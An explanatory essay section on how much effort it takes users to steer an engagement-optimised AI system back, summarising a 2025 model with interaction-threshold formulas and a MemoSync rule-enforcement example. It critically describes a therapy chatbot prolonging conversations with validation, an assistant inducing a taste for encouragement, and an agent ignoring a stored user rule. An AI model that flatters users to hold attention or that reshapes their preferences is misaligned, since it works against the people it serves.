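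### How much effort it takes to steer a system back

Users can also try to retrain a system through their behaviour. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) calculates how far ahead they have to think for this to be worthwhile. In the model, a deliberate part of the mind decides whether to engage with an item, and an impulsive part decides how long to stay. The algorithm is optimised to keep people as long as possible, and it can offer either a tempting item or a more rewarding one that holds attention for less time. One example is a therapy chatbot that prolongs conversations with validation and so delays progress.

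If enough other users are happy with the tempting item, the algorithm will offer it by default, and a user who wants b has to refuse a to make that known. Refusing means getting nothing this time. It pays only if the user plans over more than

r(b) / (r(b) − r(a))

interactions, where r is the item's true value to the user. Suppose the writer gets 10 from a critical reply and 8 from an encouraging one. Accepting encouragement five times gives 40. Refusing it once and then getting criticism four times also gives 40, so the writer has to look more than five interactions ahead. If encouragement is worth 9, the threshold is ten. Users who don't think that far ahead accept the tempting item every time, and the algorithm keeps offering it.

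A small button for expressing disinterest can reduce the burden. Pressing it has to cost the user a little, so that it conveys a real preference. Users can then accept some tempting items while still making clear that they want something else. With a cost of c, the threshold becomes

(r(b) − (k · r(a) − c)) / (r(b) − r(a))

where k is the time b holds the user's attention divided by the time a does. If encouraging conversations last twice as long, k is one half. With values of 10 and 9 and a cost of 1, the threshold falls from 10 interactions to 6.5. The effort helps because the algorithm can observe it and learn from it. Searching through old chats to delete a memory may take far more effort without telling the system what the user wants instead.

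A direct instruction should be even easier, if the system follows it. *MemoSync* lets a user make a stored rule mandatory for the next task and then see whether the agent followed it. In its example, the agent ignored a rule about how to record an amount of money, the user enforced the rule, and the agent recorded the amount correctly on the next run. A writer could similarly require the system to give one serious criticism of every draft.

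All of this assumes that users know what they want. Shirali acknowledges assuming that people know how much each item is worth to them, and also keeps their interests fixed during a session. An assistant that induces a taste for encouragement changes how much the replies are worth to the writer. As the writer comes to value an encouraging reply at 8, then 9, then 9.5, the number of interactions they have to plan for rises from 5 to 10 to 20. Once they value encouragement more than criticism, they have no reason to steer the system back. A button or a reset page won't help a writer who no longer wants to use it, so the company would have to take the initiative. For example, it could show both styles side by side every few months and ask what the writer hopes to get from the assistant.
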